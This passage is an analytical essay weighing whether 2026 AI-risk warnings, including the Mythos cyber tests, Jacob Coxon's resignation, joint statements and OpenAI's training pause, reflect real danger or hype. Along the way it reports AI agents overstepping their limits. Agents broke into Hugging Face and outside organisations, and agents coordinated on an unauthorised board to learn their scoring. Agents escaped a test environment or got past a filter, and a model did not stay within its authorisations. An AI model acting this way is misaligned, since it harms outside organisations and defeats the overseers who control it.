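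The institute also noted that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10.

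The institute relies on companies for early access, and Anthropic helps to pay for one of its research funds, so it isn't completely disinterested. But it published the model's failures along with its successes, and others have checked the claims against different evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together:

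- **Exploiting a known flaw.** Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.
- **Finding flaws in the first place.** Here the advance is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

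Anthropic's Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, replied that those models had to be told where to look and often reported flaws in code that had none. Schneier, a security expert, thought preparing was more urgent than ever.

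On exploiting flaws, outside tests did not fall well short of Anthropic's claims, as they should have if the company had invented the danger to impress investors. The tests can't show why Anthropic publicised the results so heavily, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that judging the company's motives was not the institute's job. The tests could have confirmed the danger whether Anthropic was worried about it or had chosen its most impressive true finding. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the publicity for Mythos with the publicity for equally alarming findings that make the company look careless, such as its own models' break-ins at outside organisations.

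### Four people who left

Individual researchers have less control over publicity than companies do, and usually more to lose. The table compares four who left with a warning.

| Who left | Main claim | What they stood to lose or gain | Spread | What later evidence confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | AI could surpass people much sooner than he had thought, and might cause a catastrophe | Gave up a senior job at 75; gained freedom to speak | New York Times interview, then worldwide coverage | Rapid progress in AI; no catastrophe so far |
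| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | Left under OpenAI's strict exit terms; joined Anthropic within weeks | 6.1 million views | OpenAI closed his team, which insiders said never got its promised computing power |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Left a safety job to pursue poetry | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Too general to check |
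| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and their own staff believed AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Gave up Anthropic shares; kept OpenAI shares; became famous | Over 100 million views within days | Colleagues confirmed the belief; the danger itself remains unproven |

Fame and expertise don't explain the differences in reach. If the public mainly deferred to experts, Coxon's warning should have spread the least. Hinton was one of the most respected scientists in the field, and Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had almost no online presence and hadn't been known for strong views on safety, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times.

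Leike's claim was the easiest for outsiders to check, and it held up. Coxon's prediction was far more frightening and much harder to check. This fits the idea that audiences reward drama more than detail, but it is weak support because the two cases differed in so many other ways.

Coxon gave up Anthropic shares whose value is hard to estimate. Mills reports that staff had to stay six months before any shares became theirs, and that Coxon left after four. The Standard says he left before his shares had "fully vested", which could mean that he kept some, but Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), a French report from the same news agency, also says he left before acquiring any. It adds that most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic listed in November.

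If he had been due $4 million in shares over four years, in equal instalments, staying two more months would have let him keep the first six months' worth, or $500,000. The other $3.5 million would have been pay for work he had not yet done, and anyone who resigned would have lost it. The size of his actual grant isn't public. Giving up the shares is still good evidence that he wasn't trying to raise the value of his own Anthropic stock, because he no longer had any, but it doesn't rule out that he wanted attention.

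Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon was also worse for Anthropic than it first looked. The headlines were about his estimate of more than 10 percent, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Claiming that AI is terribly powerful might help a company sell shares, but admitting that it doesn't know how to control that AI is much less useful as advertising.

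Jacobin calls statements like Coxon's and Hubinger's "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Jacobin's columnist assumes that Anthropic approved Hubinger's statement, while Stanciuc describes it as unprompted. Neither gives evidence, but the difference matters because an approved statement would be a better indication of the company's interests than a spontaneous one.

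Several colleagues supported Coxon's account of what AI staff believe, but they weren't fully independent. Joe Benton, who called it "broadly accurate", had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon at school and had himself left Anthropic two weeks earlier. Benton could still know what his colleagues thought, but his agreement is weaker evidence than that of someone with no ties to Coxon.

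### What the view counts measure

X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can produce several views without reading the post. Lichtenberg refers at one point to 100 million accounts, but the number of people who saw Coxon's post must have been smaller. If each of them saw it four times, and each person who saw Leike's post saw it twice, Coxon's 100 million views would represent 25 million people and Leike's 6.1 million views about 3 million. Coxon's post would then have reached about 8 times as many people as Leike's, though it had about 16 times as many views.

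The counts also cover different periods. Sharma's figure is for 48 hours, while Coxon's was above 115 million after about a day and above 170 million by late September. Even so, Coxon got more than 100 times as many views as Sharma in less time, and no plausible correction would remove a gap that large. Hinton has no comparable count because he announced his departure through a newspaper.

View counts also don't distinguish agreement from outrage, and many people shared Coxon's post to mock it. X's recommendation system could also have multiplied a small early lead, much as the download counts did in the music experiment.

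Other signs of attention match the view counts. Brett Neely, an editor at the American broadcaster NPR, told Rose (2026), in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough*, that the story had increased the audience's interest in AI and the pace of coverage. The pollster David Shor, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that AI's importance to American voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

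### Why Coxon's warning travelled further

Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public had turned against AI data centres. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone was campaigning against them. Opposition became the majority view in polls in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

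Hostility to data centres could explain why politicians were ready to listen. Senators as far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders took up the warning within about two days. It explains the number of views less convincingly, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and his post reached about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. In addition, people object to data centres mainly because of electricity bills and local disruption, which have little to do with extinction. If this hostility drove the response, Coxon's post should have spread fastest in places with a disputed project, which researchers could check with location data.

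The incidents of July 2026 are a better candidate. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

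Neither Leike nor Sharma could point to anything like this. Coxon did. He called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. People who had read about the break-ins had a good reason to take him more seriously than his predecessors. But new evidence alone doesn't explain the timing. The attack became public in mid-July and METR's report came out on 26 August, while interest began to surge on 8 September, when Coxon gave his own account of what insiders think but reported no new incident.

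A *preference cascade* could explain the delay. Mowshowitz describes this as a process in which people who already hold a view privately start saying it once they see others do so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small difference between two groups can determine whether such a process spreads. Suppose 100 people at AI companies are privately worried. One will speak out regardless, the second will speak if one other person has, the third if two others have, and so on. All 100 end up speaking. But if the second person needs to see two people speak first, only the first person speaks.

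On this account, Leike and Coxon could have said the same thing to nearly the same audience and gotten completely different results. Hubinger and other insiders backed Coxon within a day or so, and Robert O'Callahan later resigned from a Google team working on faster AI chips because he thought progress was already too fast. But we would also see a run of similar statements if everyone were reacting to the July break-ins. Lichtenberg's second explanation, an availability cascade, fits as well, since constant repetition of the story could have made extinction seem more likely.

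Knowing people's private opinions would help to distinguish these explanations. In a preference cascade, people's public statements change while their private estimates stay much the same. If repetition or new evidence was responsible, their private estimates should have risen too. A survey of the same researchers in August and October could have shown whether they did, but a single poll taken after the event can't.

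Fundraising alone can't explain why Coxon's warning spread much further than Sharma's. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Coxon resigned, which certainly gave business reporters another reason to cover him. But the company was also raising money when Sharma resigned, and announced a $30 billion investment round that month. Fundraising may have mattered more in September because the public could soon buy the shares.

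### How much of it was organised

Coxon says he decided to quit on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. People in that community quickly promoted his post. Before leaving he met, among others, Daniel Kokotajlo, who told him the decision was right, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He told the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

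Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence was also trying to book interviews for him on 9 September, the day after the post. That same day, a Fox News host asked him whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all". RedState, a conservative American site, argues in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) that this answer was false. He made a narrower claim to the Post, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The email doesn't contradict that claim, but it fits badly with his answer on television.

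The firm's clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky, so its staff had a professional interest in the message. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, they would be availability entrepreneurs, and they weren't the only ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that groups worried about AI were already recruiting creators of videos about romance novels and tech tips to warn their followers about it. As Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out, none of this shows that Coxon's claims were false.

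It also explains little of the post's 170 million views. Campaigners had promoted similar warnings for years without reaching anything like that audience. Ten friends can give a post early attention, which may matter a great deal on a site that favours what is already popular, but they can't make millions of strangers care. According to a Washington Post report quoted in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026), there is little evidence for the stronger accusation that Coxon was a plant. Althouse is suspicious of Coxon's denials and reads "little evidence" as an admission that there was some.

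Mowshowitz argues against the idea that the companies themselves were behind the alarm. Most of the people who talked in a set of interviews about existential risk were former employees. He says current staff face pressure not to speak, especially at Anthropic, and that a company trying to spread fear wouldn't silence the people best placed to do it. Coxon similarly writes in his thread that senior people tone down their fears in the press and express them in private. If both are right, deliberate exaggeration by staff is unlikely, because it would make their public statements more alarming than their private ones. A company could still prefer that its chief executive deliver the warnings, in words it controls.

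### Two joint statements

People who sign a joint statement share the risk of speaking out. The most famous such statement on AI is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

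The center said it wanted to create *common knowledge* of how many experts took the danger seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In Granovetter's example, common knowledge could get all 100 people talking at once, because each would learn that she was not alone. The statement's shortness helped. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that people might object to small details in a longer text.

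Meyer suspects that the sentence's lack of detail also suited the executives because it let them make their technology sound powerful without committing to anything. Altman's record partly supports this suspicion. Two months before signing the statement, which asked for no particular policy, he had criticised the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which would have required a sacrifice from OpenAI. He said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though the statement had even less detail. Still, a person can honestly believe that AI is dangerous and that a six-month pause is a bad remedy.

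Commercial motives don't explain why people with nothing to sell signed. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist, signed even though doing so might draw attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with one of these problems in time.

That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement may have helped, but so may ChatGPT's popularity and months of lobbying. The statement can't have created much common knowledge among the general public, given how many people were shocked in September 2026 to learn that AI researchers talk about extinction.

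In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Such pacing could delay their own employers' products. Lichtenberg reports that they signed after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment.

Junior staff risked little by signing a letter that their bosses also signed, and some may have felt that refusing was riskier. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of what 1,100 people privately thought than it would be without the founders' signatures. A record of the signing order would help explain why junior staff signed. If most of them signed only after the founders did, copying or a wish to please would be more plausible than if they had signed first. Shared evidence would explain the signatures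 just as well, since employees of these companies probably knew more about the escape than anyone else did.

The letter also spread much less than Coxon's post two months later, although it had more than a thousand signatories, who could point to a recent incident. A young man giving up his shares made a better story than a list of signatures because reporters could follow him, interview him and argue about his motives.

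### When OpenAI stopped its own work

A company gives up more by stopping work on a product than by signing a letter. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks in August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

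On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI had a large business to lose when it made these decisions, unlike when it announced GPT-2. Idle computers are expensive, and customers who want a newer model can buy one from a rival. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have issued another warning and released the product anyway. Shelving the release is therefore good evidence that OpenAI believed it had a real problem with this model.

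Even a company that thought superintelligence was a fantasy would have had reason to hold the model back, because a model that exceeds its permissions could damage a customer's systems and land the company in court. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the break-in, and a second public failure could have hurt it far more than a delay. Fear of lawsuits, fear of regulators and real concern about losing control could each explain the decision.

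OpenAI's next steps with the model would be more informative. If it released GPT-6.1 Astra after a few weeks with similar test results, the delay would look more like an attempt to let the attention pass. The safety explanation would be stronger if OpenAI spent months fixing the fault while competitors gained customers.

Investors' reaction is no easier to interpret than it was for Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and The Standard says a funding round in November valued it at $1.25 trillion. Technology shares had fallen in the meantime, so the lower valuation can't be attributed to the pause.

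In the TechCrunch discussion that 凤凰网科技 summarises, the editor Anthony Ha said that companies seemed less and less sure they could predict or control their own models, and that this uncertainty was itself a risk. He also considered Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" a personal hunch with no calculation behind it. A reader can accept both points, because there is documentation for the break-ins but not for the probability.

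### Executives who dismissed the warnings

Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia and stood to lose chip sales in a slowdown, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which was spending heavily on AI while trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, also argued against a broad slowdown and said safeguards would allow development to continue.

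A company that is behind can gain or lose from a slowdown. One that applied only to the leaders would help Meta catch up, while one that applied to everybody could keep it behind. Elon Musk's xAI was also behind, yet he supported Amodei's call to slow down. The heads of two companies in similar positions therefore drew opposite conclusions, which suggests that commercial interest alone didn't determine what they said. Musk had been warning about AI since before OpenAI existed, so his earlier beliefs are a simpler explanation for his support.

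Meta's consistency is harder to interpret. Nobody from the company signed the 2023 statement, and three years later, after the break-ins, Zuckerberg still saw no need for a general slowdown. An executive with a strong interest in carrying on might refuse to change his mind in response to bad news. But an executive who had always expected AI agents to cause accidents that engineers could fix would have had no reason to change his mind after the events of July.

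Altman changed his position, from criticising a pause in 2023 to supporting a slower pace in 2026. By then OpenAI's own agents had attacked another business, which was both new evidence about the danger and a new reason to seem responsible in public. A slowdown that also bound OpenAI's rivals would have hurt the company less than stopping alone.
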